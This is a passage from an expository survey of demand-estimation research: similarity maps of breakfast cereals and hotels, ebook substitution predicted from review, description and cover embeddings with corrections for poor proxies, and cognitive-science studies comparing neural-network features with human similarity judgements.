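Here $q_{jt}$ and $p_{jt}$ are the sales and price of cereal $j$ in a given market and week, and $b_j$ is its own-price elasticity. The cross-price elasticity $f(d_{jk})$ is the percentage by which sales of $j$ rise when the price of cereal $k$ rises by 1%. With 86 cereals there are 7,310 cross-price elasticities, too many to estimate one by one. The regression models them all with the same cubic function of the distance $d_{jk}$ between the two cereals, so it needs only four coefficients to describe them.

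The sales data determine that curve, and it could have come out flat or sloped the wrong way. On the survey distances it falls steadily, from 0.121 for two cereals at the same point to about 0.013 for the two furthest apart. When the economists computed distances from sugar, fibre and fat instead, and allowed for whether a cereal was aimed at children, adults or families, the curve was nearly flat and did not fall consistently. The 2022 estimates show the effect on particular pairs:

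| Cross-price elasticity | Survey distances | Nutritional distances |
|---|---|---|
| Cocoa Pebbles and Cocoa Krispies | 0.106 | 0.069 |
| Honey Nut Cheerios and Honey Graham Oh!s | 0.095 | 0.040 |
| Honey Nut Cheerios and Cocoa Pebbles | 0.045 | 0.065 |

The slope of the curve is the best evidence in the study that similarity judgements carry information about demand. The regression assumes that prices are unrelated to unmeasured demand after controlling for product and season. Magnolfi and colleagues checked this by using the price of the same cereal in other cities as an instrument. The curve kept its shape but moved up, and the median cross-price elasticity rose from 0.051 to 0.090, so the overall amount of switching is less certain than the shape of the curve.

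The regression's fit is much weaker evidence. It explains 83.4% of the variation in sales if every pair of cereals has the same cross-price elasticity, 83.7% with nutritional distances and 83.8% with survey distances. Most of the variation comes from changes in a cereal's own price, which all three versions handle equally well. Letting some dimensions of the map count for more than others raised the figure to 97.3%, but this jump is hard to believe, since it came from five extra coefficients and left the elasticities almost unchanged. The 83.8% and 97.3% figures may not be comparable, because statistical software sometimes computes the measure differently for nonlinear regressions.

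### Coordinates as features

The other model is a mixed logit, much like the one Berry and colleagues used for cars, but with each cereal's six coordinates in place of its measured features. The model can be fitted without knowing what the coordinates mean, but the resulting weights can't be interpreted.

Using nutrition or coordinates in the model gives similar estimates of how strongly buyers react to a cereal's own price, but considerably different estimates of what they buy instead. To show this, Magnolfi and colleagues sorted the cereals by hand into five groups. A cereal loses sales when its price rises, and the table gives the percentage of those sales that goes to an average cereal in the same group.

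| Group | Regression, nutrition | Regression, survey | Mixed logit, nutrition | Mixed logit, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 2.3 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fruit | 2.9 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Low sugar | 6.5 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Honey | 4.6 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Other | 4.4 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The mixed logit with nutritional features repeats the red bus error. It predicts that 0.4% of lost sales go to an average chocolate cereal and 0.6% to an average cereal of any other group, whichever group the buyers are leaving. Its varying weights should in principle prevent this, but the 2022 estimates suggest that tastes for sugar and fat hardly varied beyond what income and children explained, and without variation in tastes a mixed logit behaves like an ordinary one. With the survey coordinates, the model predicts that buyers who leave a chocolate cereal are more than five times as likely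 to move to a given chocolate cereal as to a given low-sugar one.

When the economists put the three nutritional measures and the six coordinates into one model, consumers' tastes varied widely for two of the coordinates but did not clearly vary for any of the nutritional measures. The survey therefore did better than the nutrition label, but this doesn't show that it would do better than measured features in general. A researcher could have recorded whether a cereal tastes of chocolate, which might have closed much of the gap.

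The mixed logit also has the weakness that its results can depend on how the map is rotated. The triplets fix only the distances between cereals, so rotating the whole map leaves the algorithm's objective unchanged. But the mixed logit assumes that the unexplained variation in tastes along one coordinate is independent of the variation along the others, and rotating the axes changes what that assumption implies. Two researchers with the same survey could therefore estimate somewhat different substitution patterns. The regression on plain distances does not have this problem.

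### Alike, or interchangeable?

Magnolfi and colleagues concluded in their published 2025 article that the survey information leads to "more plausible substitution patterns and better fit". Plausibility is an unreliable standard here, because the same intuition may have led respondents to judge chocolate cereals alike and the economists to judge a model plausible if it predicts that buyers switch between them.

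People can find two products alike and still refuse to substitute one for the other. The nearest neighbour of Kellogg's Frosted Flakes on the map is the Malt-O-Meal version, but a shopper who cares about the brand may see the resemblance and never buy the Malt-O-Meal cereal. People can also notice a difference that does not affect what they buy. The regression that allowed the six dimensions to have different weights gave one of them a weight of zero, which suggests that respondents distinguished cereals in a way that did not affect shoppers' switching. Psychologists have long studied what people attend to when they judge similarity, and it need not be what they attend to in a shop. Magnolfi and colleagues accept that similarity and substitution can differ, and treat the distances as an input to the demand model rather than as a measure of substitution.

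Household purchases offer a partial check on the survey map. The economists built a second map from a panel of households, placing two cereals close together if families who had ever bought one had often bought the other too. They then re-estimated the regression with the new distances. The own-price elasticities from the two maps correlated at 0.987, but this is weak evidence of agreement because those elasticities hardly depend on distances. The cross-price elasticities correlated at 0.507, so the maps agree moderately about which cereals compete. Neither map can be treated as the truth. The purchase map, for example, can make Froot Loops and bran flakes look like substitutes because a family buys one for a child and the other for a parent, even if no one in the house would exchange one for the other.

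It would be better to watch what people do when their first choice disappears. India's ban on Chinese apps made this possible on a large scale. In *Blocking the Giants*, Sun (2024) found that the degree of substitution between two apps correlated with the similarity of their descriptions. This supports the inference that similar products are substitutes, but the study measured similarity by comparing texts rather than by asking people.

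When a shop runs out of an item in a grocery order for collection, it may offer a replacement. Zeyveld (2024), in *Demand Estimation When Consumers' Preferences Vary over Time*, used data on these substitutions and found patterns in two product categories that conditional logit cannot produce. In that model, knowing what a shopper bought does not help predict how she ranks the other goods. Zeyveld argues more broadly that both conditional and mixed logit miss important patterns when the same person wants different things at different times. A household that wants something sweet one week and something plain the next would be an example. Accurate measures of how similar the cereals are would not fix this, because the error is in how the models represent the shopper's preferences.

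### Recommendations in place of a survey

A survey works only if respondents know the products. Most Americans can compare two cereals, but few could compare two hotels in Anaheim. McClure, who co-wrote the cereal study, therefore took the triplets for *Using Default Recommendations in Demand Estimation* (2026) from Google Travel, which lists up to six other hotels that "people also viewed" next to each hotel. He treated listed hotels as closer to the reference hotel than unlisted ones, and hotels higher on the list as closer than those below them, then ran the same algorithm.

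Google's lists of suggestions for 310 hotels in Orange County, California, look sensible. On average, the first suggestion is 0.97 miles from the reference hotel and the sixth is 2.27 miles away, while hotels of the same class that Google did not suggest are 4.56 miles away. About 40% of the suggestions are in the same quality class as the reference hotel, compared with 21% of the other hotels within three miles.

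McClure then used a four-dimensional map in a mixed logit of monthly hotel bookings. The closest substitutes in this model tended to be nearby and of the same class, more so than in a model with a few measured features. This evidence is weak, however, because the data could not identify the price weight, which he fixed in advance to match an earlier study, and the estimated spread of tastes on each coordinate was smaller than its standard error. The bookings provided so little information that the sensible substitutes may mostly reflect the sensible lists used as input. McClure presents the results more as a check that the method gives reasonable answers where measured features are lacking than as proof that it does better.

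Google may also favour hotels that bring in more revenue, and it does not publish its rule for choosing which hotels to show. In every class except luxury, hotels with the same parent company as the reference hotel were significantly more likely to appear on its list, even after McClure allowed for distance and quality. This could be because travellers are loyal to a chain, and he could not separate that loyalty from commercial favouritism. He was somewhat reassured that hotels from the same parent company were rarest in first place on the list.

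To see how much favouritism would matter, he simulated a market with 50 products and pushed five of them up the rankings. The estimates of substitution to each product's closest rival were accurate at first but got worse as the favoured five took up more of the lists. Even at the highest setting, the five filled only about 3.4 of the ten places on an average list, so the simulation does not cover a platform that sells most of its slots. The simulation also started from lists that ranked products by their true substitution, which no real platform is known to provide.

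McClure's main defence is that the mixed logit can put zero weight on a coordinate that does not help to explain bookings. This protects against suggestions that are irrelevant to demand, but less against suggestions that change what people book. Suppose Google lists hotel B next to hotel A because B pays a higher commission, and travellers who find A full click on B. The bookings will then show that B is a close substitute for A, and the model will give the coordinate weight. As long as Google kept its lists the same, a researcher could predict bookings well from such a map without learning which hotel the travellers would have picked on their own.

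## Ebooks described by their text and cover images

Sales data rarely show what a buyer would have chosen instead, but an experimenter can remove a person's first choice and ask them to choose again. *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (Compiani, Morozov and Seiler, 2025) did this with ten books from Amazon's bestseller lists. The aim was to test whether a computer could learn which products compete from the text and images on their web pages, without a survey like the one about cereals.

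Each participant saw four mysteries, three fantasy novels and three self-help books, and picked the one they would buy in a real bookshop. The page showed each book's cover, author, genre, year, length and plot description, along with five customer reviews. The researchers then removed the chosen book, and the participant picked again from the other nine. They recruited 10,775 people in June 2024 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They excluded those who failed the comprehension questions, did not finish or took less than a minute, which left 9,265.

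Nobody had to pay for a book, so the choices were hypothetical, but participants seem to have thought about them. They spent an average of 1.3 minutes on the two choices and responded to prices. More than 60% of those who first picked a mystery picked another the second time, when only three of the nine remaining books were mysteries.

### Why ask twice?

Researchers usually test a model by predicting data held back from fitting. With sales data, this is a weak test of substitution, as the bus example showed, because the held-back purchases come from shoppers who faced much the same products as everyone else. A second choice shows which product each person would pick if their first choice were unavailable.

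Compiani and colleagues therefore fitted every model to first choices only and kept the second choices to test them. First choices contain some information about substitution, because the researchers randomly varied the order of the books and their prices (from $3 to $7) between participants. If *The Housemaid* gains more readers than other books do when *The Inmate* is expensive, the two are probably close substitutes. Because prices were random, the researchers also did not need instruments.

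A fitted model gives the share of people who choose each book from any list. To get second choices from these shares, they used the identity

$$P(k \text{ second} \mid j \text{ first}) = \frac{s_k^{(j)} - s_k}{s_j}$$

where $s_j$ and $s_k$ are the shares of books $j$ and $k$ when all ten are available, and $s_k^{(j)}$ is the share of $k$ once $j$ is gone. Anyone who joins $k$ after the removal must have come from $j$. If 20% of people choose $j$, and the share of $k$ rises from 10% to 16% without it, then 6 out of every 20 readers of $j$, or 30%, have $k$ as their second choice. Under plain logit the expression simplifies to $s_k/(1-s_j)$, so the model sends readers of any book to the other nine in proportion to their popularity.

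### From a review to a feature

The researchers described the covers using four neural networks already trained to sort photographs into classes such as "cup" or "sofa". They removed the last layer, which assigns the class, and kept the list of numbers that feeds into it as the cover's embedding. For titles, descriptions and reviews, they tried two methods based on counting words and two language models, the Universal Sentence Encoder and a Sentence Transformer. The language models give similar numbers to passages with similar meanings, even if the wording differs. A book's review embedding is the average over its reviews.

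One of the image networks produces 512 numbers per product, far too many for a mixed logit. Principal component analysis shortened the lists. It finds the direction along which the products differ most, then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found. A book's positions along these directions are its principal components. Because the analysis compares only products in the same category, it discards whatever they share, such as looking like a book.

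The components then serve as features in a mixed logit. Participant $i$ gets this utility from book $j$:

$$U_{ij} = \delta_j + \alpha_i\,p_{ij} + \beta\,r_{ij} + \sum_m \theta_{im}\,z_{jm} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the price, $r_{ij}$ is the book's place in the list, and $z_{jm}$ is its position on component $m$. The weight $\theta_{im}$ varies between people with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_m$. The constant $\delta_j$ covers the book's average appeal, so the components do not have to explain why some books are popular. They affect only which books appeal to the same people, because the taste terms of books $j$ and $k$ have covariance

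$$\sum_m \sigma_m^2\, z_{jm}\, z_{km}$$

People who like a book far out on one side of an axis tend to like other books far out on that side and dislike books far out on the opposite side.

The researchers used the Akaike information criterion to decide which weights should vary. It is defined as $\text{AIC} = 2K - 2\ln L$, where $K$ is the number of quantities the model estimates and $L$ is the probability it gives to the observed first choices. Lower is better, so an extra quantity is worth including only if it raises $\ln L$ by more than 1. The algorithm starts from plain logit and tries a varying weight on price or on any one of the first six components, then on every pair, and so on until the AIC stops falling. The researchers repeated this for all 16 combinations of material and embedding method and kept the model with the lowest AIC.

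The winning model used reviews, encoded with the Universal Sentence Encoder, and let the weights on the first two components vary. One component separates self-help from fiction and the other separates fantasy from mystery, although the algorithm was not given the genres.

### How well the models predicted second choices

For each type of material, the table shows the version with the lowest AIC. The last column is the root mean squared error over all 90 ordered pairs of books.

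| Model | Weights that vary between people | AIC | Error in second-choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | None | 41,006.7 | 0.091 |
| Measured attributes | Pages, year | 40,990.7 | 0.081 |
| Covers | Price, components 1 and 6 | 40,990.5 | 0.085 |
| Descriptions | Components 1 and 5 | 40,986.4 | 0.076 |
| Reviews | Components 1 and 2 | 40,981.9 | 0.070 |

The attribute model reduced the error of plain logit by 11.7% and the review model by 23%. The review model also had the lowest second-choice error of all the models considered, so someone with only the first choices would have picked the best model. Adding measured attributes or cover components to the review model did not help, because the estimated variation in tastes for them was zero.

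There are two reasons to think the reviews' advantage over attributes is somewhat smaller than this. First, the attribute model selected by AIC used only pages and year. The review model's error is about 10% lower than the 0.078 of a model with varying weights on price, pages, year and genre. Second, the selection of books may have favoured the review model. To avoid favouring any model, the researchers chose the ten books out of 60 bestsellers whose embeddings varied most. But they measured the variation in text with the Universal Sentence Encoder, the same language model that later performed best.

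The researchers also changed their model. An earlier version of the paper, Compiani, Morozov and Seiler (2023), used a nested logit in which a separate parameter for each pair of products depended on how similar their images and text were. The plan that the researchers registered before the experiment also specified a model with correlations between pairs of products. They switched to mixed logit because it performed better. If they judged performance by the second choices, those choices were not an entirely independent test of the final model.

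All the models still leave a lot unexplained. With nine books remaining, the average second-choice probability is only 0.11, so an error of 0.07 is large. The next table adds up the published probabilities within each genre to show how far the predictions fall short. It gives the percentage of people whose second choice was in the same genre as their first.

| First choice | Observed | Plain logit | Attributes | Reviews |
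|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dopamine Detox* (self-help) | 60 | 25 | 36 | 44 |
| *Please Tell Me* (mystery) | 63 | 36 | 38 | 41 |
| *The Ashes & The Star-Cursed King* (fantasy) | 52 | 17 | 21 | 22 |

The review model closes about half the gap between plain logit and the truth for the self-help book, but only a fifth of it for the mystery and a seventh for the fantasy novel. The fantasy novel's closest substitute was another book in the same series, which 27.5% of its readers chose next. The review model predicts 10.4% and ranks three mysteries and another fantasy novel above that book. The two books are close together on the map, so the model had information about their similarity but made too little use of it. Compiani and colleagues suggest that first choices varied too little to reveal the substitutes for some books.

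Errors of this size could change a decision about a merger. A publisher that owns two close substitutes can raise the price of one and still sell the other to many of the readers who switch. In simulated mergers between the publisher of *Dopamine Detox* and the publisher of each of the other two self-help books, plain logit predicted average price rises of 3% and 3.7%, while the review model predicted 5.6% and 8.9%. A regulator who challenges any merger expected to raise prices by more than 5% would approve both mergers using plain logit and challenge both using the review model.

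### Forty categories on Amazon

The method doesn't require a new survey or list of attributes for each market. Compiani and colleagues also tried it on 40 categories of Amazon products, from cat litter to tablets, using the 15 most purchased products in each. They combined purchase records from 2019 and 2020 with the products' images, titles, descriptions and 100 most recent reviews.

The AIC fell relative to plain logit in every category, by 23.3 on average and by at least 5.6. The researchers regard a fall of 5 as very strong support. That standard suits a comparison between two models, but the algorithm tries roughly a hundred per category even before it combines features, so the best one will look good partly by luck. Luck might explain some of the smallest falls, but it can hardly explain the fall of 111.5 for tablets. In the four electronics categories with measured attributes, text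 or images also gave a lower AIC than the attributes did.

It is hard to guess which kind of material will work best. Images gave the best fit for Xbox games and product titles for blouses. The researchers advise collecting several kinds and comparing them.

Amazon's records contain no second choices, so a better AIC is the main evidence that the substitution patterns improved. The predicted share of a product's buyers who would switch to its closest substitute rises from 22% under plain logit to 47% on average. That makes the predictions less uniform but not necessarily more accurate. For instance, if Amazon stopped selling the Fire HD 8 tablet, the attribute model predicts that 94% of its buyers would buy the Fire 7 instead, while the model based on descriptions predicts 59%.

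Prices on Amazon were not random either. In some categories the estimated price weight was positive, as if buyers preferred to pay more, probably because prices rose when demand was high. The researchers did not correct for this. They argue that predictions about removing a product remain valid, but that argument is not fully convincing, because price changes also provide much of the evidence about which products compete.

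### A cover is a clue to the genre

Compiani and colleagues describe the link between embeddings and substitution as correlational, and they do not assume that anyone looks at the cover or reads the reviews. The fantasy covers in the experiment have dark colours, skulls and swords, and the self-help covers have plain lettering on yellow. A cover embedding can therefore predict that fantasy readers will switch to another fantasy novel even if they care only about the story.

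This is good enough for questions about changes that don't affect the embeddings, such as a new price, a tax or a book going out of print. But suppose the publisher of *Dopamine Detox* puts a skull and a sword on the cover. Its embedding would move towards the fantasy novels, and the model would predict that it now competes with them, even though the text is the same. To forecast the effect of a new cover, the publisher needs to know how covers affect readers' choices, for example from an experiment that shows the same book with different covers. The model also can't predict whether the new cover would sell more copies overall, because the constant $\delta_j$ absorbs each book's average appeal.

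The same problem arises if a merger leads firms to redesign their products. Even a price change can shift a product's embedding when reviewers write things like "overpriced", so the researchers suggest checking how often reviews mention price. A product that hasn't launched has no reviews, so its embedding has to come from marketing images and descriptions, which predicted second choices less well in the experiment.

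### When the embedding is a poor proxy

Engineers trained these networks to recognise objects and compare sentences, not to predict what people buy. Researchers can retrain a network on purchases instead. Rawat (2026), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Heterogeneous Consumer Aesthetics in Fast Fashion*, used about 8.8 million purchases from the clothing chain H&M to move each buyer's embedding closer to the items they bought and further from other items in the same category. This should bring the features closer to what buyers respond to, though purchases also reflect what H&M chose to promote.

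Timothy Christensen and Compiani instead accept that the embedding is imperfect and try to correct the predictions. They begin *From Unstructured Data to Demand Counterfactuals* from the observation that proxies can be wrong about the attributes that drive choices, and they show that this pushes a mixed logit back towards plain logit. Suppose an embedding places two novels that the same readers love on opposite sides of an axis. A large $\sigma_m$ on that axis would imply that fans of one dislike the other, which the choices contradict, so the fitting procedure makes $\sigma_m$ smaller. If every $\sigma_m$ reaches zero, only plain logit is left. (Omitted quality in the car data did a different kind of damage, by biasing the weight on price.)

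Hand-coded features can have the same problem. The economist Aviv Nevo used his own judgment to label breakfast cereals as mushy or not. Christensen and Compiani simulated a cereal market in which his labels were exactly right, then gave the model slightly corrupted ones, averaging 0.95 for a mushy cereal and 0.05 for the rest. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals for switching between two firms' mushy cereals contained the true value well under half the time. With Christensen and Compiani's correction, they contained it 97% of the time.

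The correction works because a wrong picture of which books are similar also produces errors in the first choices, where the researcher can see them. Let $\hat\gamma$ stand for everything in the fitted model that affects choices, including the covariances above. Let $k_i(\hat\gamma)$ be the prediction of interest for participant $i$, such as the probability of moving from one particular book to another. The corrected estimate is

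$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[k_i(\hat\gamma) + c_i \cdot \big(d_i - \sigma_i(\hat\gamma)\big)\Big]$$

where $d_i$ records the participant's actual first choice, $\sigma_i(\hat\gamma)$ contains the predicted probabilities, and $c_i$ is a set of weights that converts errors in first choices into an adjustment to the prediction.

For example, suppose a single number $\gamma$ describes how much two mysteries appeal to the same people. Raising $\gamma$ by 1 adds 50 percentage points to the predicted share of readers who would switch from the first to the second if the first disappeared, and 10 points to the second's predicted share when the first is expensive. If the model predicts 12% for the second's share when the first is expensive and the data show 15%, $\gamma$ is about 0.3 too low. The weight is 50/10 = 5, so the correction adds 5 × 3 = 15 points to the predicted switching.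 The weight also multiplies chance errors, so an accidental deviation of 1 point in the data would move the prediction by 5 points. When the proxies are perfect, the correction therefore makes the estimates slightly less precise.

The original model takes the positions of the ten books from the reviews and estimates only how much tastes vary along each of two axes. The correction also allows for errors in the positions, which in the book data gives the first choices much more influence over which books count as similar.

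### Judging a proxy without second choices

The calculation treats effects as proportional to the error in $\gamma$, which is reasonable only if $\hat\gamma$ is already near the truth. Christensen and Compiani check this with the statistic

$$LM_1 = n\,\hat S'\hat H^{-1}\hat S$$

where $\hat S$ is the slope of the average log-likelihood at $\hat\gamma$ and $\hat H$ measures its curvature. The fitting procedure has already found the best weights for the given embedding. If the slope is still steep, the first choices would fit better with covariances that no weights on these features can produce, and the embedding is a poor proxy. The suggested cut-off is the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each number in $\gamma$, multiplied by $\ln n$.

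A companion statistic, $LM_2$, tests whether the embedding has enough dimensions. It searches all possible extra features orthogonal to the existing ones for the one that the first choices support most. If that support is stronger than chance produces in 95% of simulations, the embedding is missing at least one dimension.

Christensen and Compiani applied both statistics to the same 9,265 participants. Using $LM_2$, they rejected the two review embeddings based on word counts and accepted the two from language models. The Universal Sentence Encoder had the lowest $LM_1$ and had also been the most accurate on second choices. With either accepted embedding, the model correctly identified the closest substitute for 40% of books before the correction and 70% after it, compared with 11% for random guessing.

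The correction raises the number of books whose closest substitute is predicted correctly from four to seven out of ten. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, the uncorrected model had predicted *Please Tell Me* as the closest substitute for all three additional books. Plain logit would predict the same, because *Please Tell Me* was the most popular book in the experiment. For one of the three, *The Ashes & The Star-Cursed King*, the corrected model identifies the other novel in the series. First choices evidently contained more information about this book's substitutes than the original model had used.

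The correction improved the hit rate or left it unchanged in 14 of the 16 combinations of material and embedding method. The hit rate measures only whether the top substitute is right, not how close the corrected probabilities are to the observed ones. All of this evidence comes from the same ten books.

The correction requires only the covariances, which stay the same if every book's position on an axis doubles and the variation in tastes along that axis halves. A researcher can use them to predict which book readers would turn to next without knowing what those readers like about it, but the correction does not let the researcher forecast the effect of a new cover.

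## Photographs of objects and human judgements of similarity

The networks that described the book covers were not designed to represent pictures as readers see them. Without using purchase data, cognitive scientists can test how closely such a network does so by comparing its features with people's judgements of how similar two pictures are.

The method rests on an idea of the psychologist Roger Shepard. In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (1987), he looked at experiments in which people or animals learned a response to one stimulus, such as a coloured light, and then met others. The chance that they gave the same response fell exponentially with the distance $d$ between the two stimuli:

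$$g(d) = e^{-d}$$

The response carries over 37% of the time at distance 1 and only 14% of the time at distance 2. Shepard worked out this psychological distance from the responses themselves, not from the wavelength of the light.

He also offered a reason for the curve. An animal that has found one berry edible must guess which others are, without knowing how wide the edible range is. Averaging over the possible ranges gives a roughly exponential curve. If that is right, things seem alike when they tend to have the same consequences, so the same features might underlie both similarity judgements and preferences.

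### Tversky's objection

A distance is the same in both directions, but the psychologist Amos Tversky showed in *Features of Similarity* (1977) that similarity often is not. People agreed more readily that North Korea is like China than that China is like North Korea. He proposed to count features instead of measuring distances. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features that people associate with $a$ and $b$, the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

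$$s(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

where $f$ measures how much a set of features matters. Suppose the shared features count for 5, those peculiar to North Korea for 1 and those peculiar to China for 6, with $\theta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. North Korea's similarity to China is then 3.9, but China's similarity to North Korea is only 1.9.

Judgements of similarity also depend on the other options. When Tversky asked in the 1970s whether Sweden, Hungary or Poland was most like Austria, people most often picked Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, they most often picked Hungary. Poland drew attention to politics and Norway to geography. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of picking Sweden over Hungary should have stayed the same. A map with fixed distances, like the one economists made of breakfast cereals, can't reproduce the reversal.

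Most of the later work uses fixed, symmetric similarities anyway, because they are much easier to fit.

### Reweighting a network's features

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, collected 120 photographs in each of six domains, such as animals, fruits and furniture. They paid more than 1,200 people on Mechanical Turk to rate the similarity of pairs within each domain from 0 to 10. Each of the 7,140 pairs in a domain received ten ratings, for a total of 428,400 across the six domains.

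They then ran the photographs through networks trained on 1.2 million images. The best of these, VGG, produces 4,096 numbers for each picture just before its final classification. Write $f_{ik}$ for the value of feature $k$ in picture $i$. The simplest prediction of similarity multiplies the two pictures' values feature by feature and adds up the products, or $\mathbf{S} = \mathbf{F}\mathbf{F}^T$ in matrix form. Peterson and colleagues gave each feature its own weight:

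$$s_{ij} = \sum_k w_k f_{ik} f_{jk}, \qquad \mathbf{S} = \mathbf{F}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{F}^T$$

For example, suppose feature 1 is positive for stripes and hooves and negative for scales, and feature 2 is positive for a grass background and negative for a stable. A zebra on grass is (1, 1), a lizard on grass is (−1, 1) and a horse in a stable is (1, −1). Without weights, the zebra's similarity to both the lizard and the horse is 0. With weights of 2 and 0.5, its similarity to the horse is 1.5 and its similarity to the lizard is −1.5.

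A model with 4,096 weights could easily fit noise in 7,140 average ratings. To discourage this, the researchers minimised the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda \sum_k w_k^2$ on large weights, and tested the fitted model on pairs they had held back. The table gives the share of variation in people's ratings that VGG's features explain.

| Domain | Unweighted | Reweighted, new pictures | Reweighted, new pairs | Reliability of human ratings |
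|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Various | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

The paper's main result is that reweighting raises the average explained variation from 0.37 to 0.68. But the two pictures in a held-back pair can each appear in other pairs used for fitting. In a stricter test, where no picture appears in both the fitting and the held-back pairs, the average is 0.49, so about 40% of the gain remains.

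The weights also depend heavily on the domain. Weights fitted to animals explain 2% of the variation for furniture, far less than using no weights at all. One reason is that pictures of animals carry little information about the features that distinguish chairs. Another is that people weigh features differently depending on what they are comparing, much as Tversky's respondents did with Austria. Peterson and colleagues liken this to attention. Fitting one set of weights to all six domains at once raised the explained variation from 30% to 60%. They report similar success when they fitted five domains and predicted the sixth, but the figure for fruits, 0.63, is higher than the reliability of the fruit ratings, so it may be an overestimate.

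In a further experiment, the researchers sorted new photographs into groups by computer, using either the original or the reweighted features, and had people learn the groups by trial and error. The experiment had 2,880 participants across all conditions, some of which used older kinds of image features. People learned groups based on the reweighted network features more easily. Reweighting the features to fit similarity ratings had therefore also improved the prediction of a different behaviour, as it should if people really use those features.

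The unweighted network's main weakness was that its similarities did not group animals into clear categories, such as primates, as people's ratings did. Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, found the same weakness when they compared deep networks with 16 people's similarity judgements of 92 objects.

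### Forty-nine dimensions from the odd one out

Reweighting VGG's features improves the fit, but nobody can say what an individual feature means. In *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments*, Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020) looked for dimensions that a person could name. They showed people photographs of three objects at a time, drawn from a set of 1,854 everyday objects, and asked which was the odd one out.

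There are about 1.06 billion ways to choose three objects out of 1,854. The collection of answers has grown since, and by the time of Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, it held 4.7 million from 12,340 people, still less than half of one percent of the possible triplets. A model has to fill in the rest. It gives each object $i$ a list of numbers $x_i$ and applies the logit rule to the three pairs:

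$$P(i, j \text{ alike}, k \text{ odd}) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}$$

Suppose there are only two dimensions, "animal" and "food", and a salmon is (1, 1), an otter (2, 0) and a lemon (0, 2). The dot product of the salmon with either of the others is 2, and that of the otter and the lemon is 0. The model predicts that 47% of people will choose the lemon as the odd one out, 47% the otter and 6% the salmon.

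The dimensions are readable because no number may be negative and the fitting procedure pushes as many numbers as it can to zero. These restrictions give Hebart's map preferred axes, which the map of cereals lacks. Rotating Hebart's map would leave the products unchanged, but it would generally make some zeros nonzero and some numbers negative.

The result was 49 dimensions. *Multidimensional Representations of Objects in Brain and Behavior* (Hebart, 2025) reports that they were largely sufficient to describe the judgements. An earlier version of the work, *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, describes dimensions for what kind of thing an object is, what people do with it and how it looks. These dimensions also predicted how people sort objects into categories and how typical they find each object of its category.

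The list of dimensions depends on what people compare. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applied the same approach to 600 photographs of materials, with 1.8 million judgements, and found 36 dimensions, such as "green" and "repetitive". Riesenhuber (2020), in *How the mind sees the world*, pointed out that Hebart's study covers only concrete things; abstract concepts such as fairness can't be photographed.

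### Teaching vision models with human judgements

Large networks need far more data than the millions of answers collected from people. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) therefore trained one model on the human answers and had it produce many more answers of its own.

They started with a large vision model, the teacher, and adjusted its description $x$ of each picture to $x' = Wx + b$. To choose $W$ and $b$, they minimised

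$$L(W, b) + \lambda \Big\lVert W - \tfrac{1}{p}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{p} W_{jj}\Big) I \Big\rVert^2$$

The first term measures how far the teacher's odd-one-out probabilities are from people's. These human probabilities came from a separate statistical model, so the teacher learned both the most common answer for each triplet and how much people disagree about it. The second term penalises any change other than stretching all $p$ dimensions equally. This preserves the teacher's existing information about closely related pictures, such as those of two breeds of dog.

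Next they used the teacher to pick the odd one out in triplets of photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of over a million images. Three photographs chosen at random would nearly always be unrelated, so they sorted the collection into 500 clusters and built ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. Finally, they fine-tuned a range of other vision models, the students, to match the teacher's probabilities.

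The teacher model agreed with people on 61.7% of Hebart's triplets. A perfect model could reach only about 66.7%, because people disagree with each other. To test the student models, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of human judgements at three levels of difficulty. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which each model picked the majority's answer.

| Triplet | Before | After | Agreement between people |
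|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different things | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| Three things of one kind | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| Two of one class, one of another | 70–94 | up to 93 | 89 |

Guessing would score 33%, so some of the original models were close to chance on the first kind of triplet. One of them placed lizards near plants and fruit because of their colour, texture or background. After the adjustment, it placed them closer to other animals. In the first row, the adjusted models scored higher than the level of agreement between people because the models are scored against the majority's answer, which individuals often depart from. In the second row, the best model did not improve.

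The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. On the broad triplets, its correlation with people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5. The adjusted models also got better at recognising new classes from one labelled example each, improving in 32 of 40 comparisons. On photographs that networks tend to misclassify, their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

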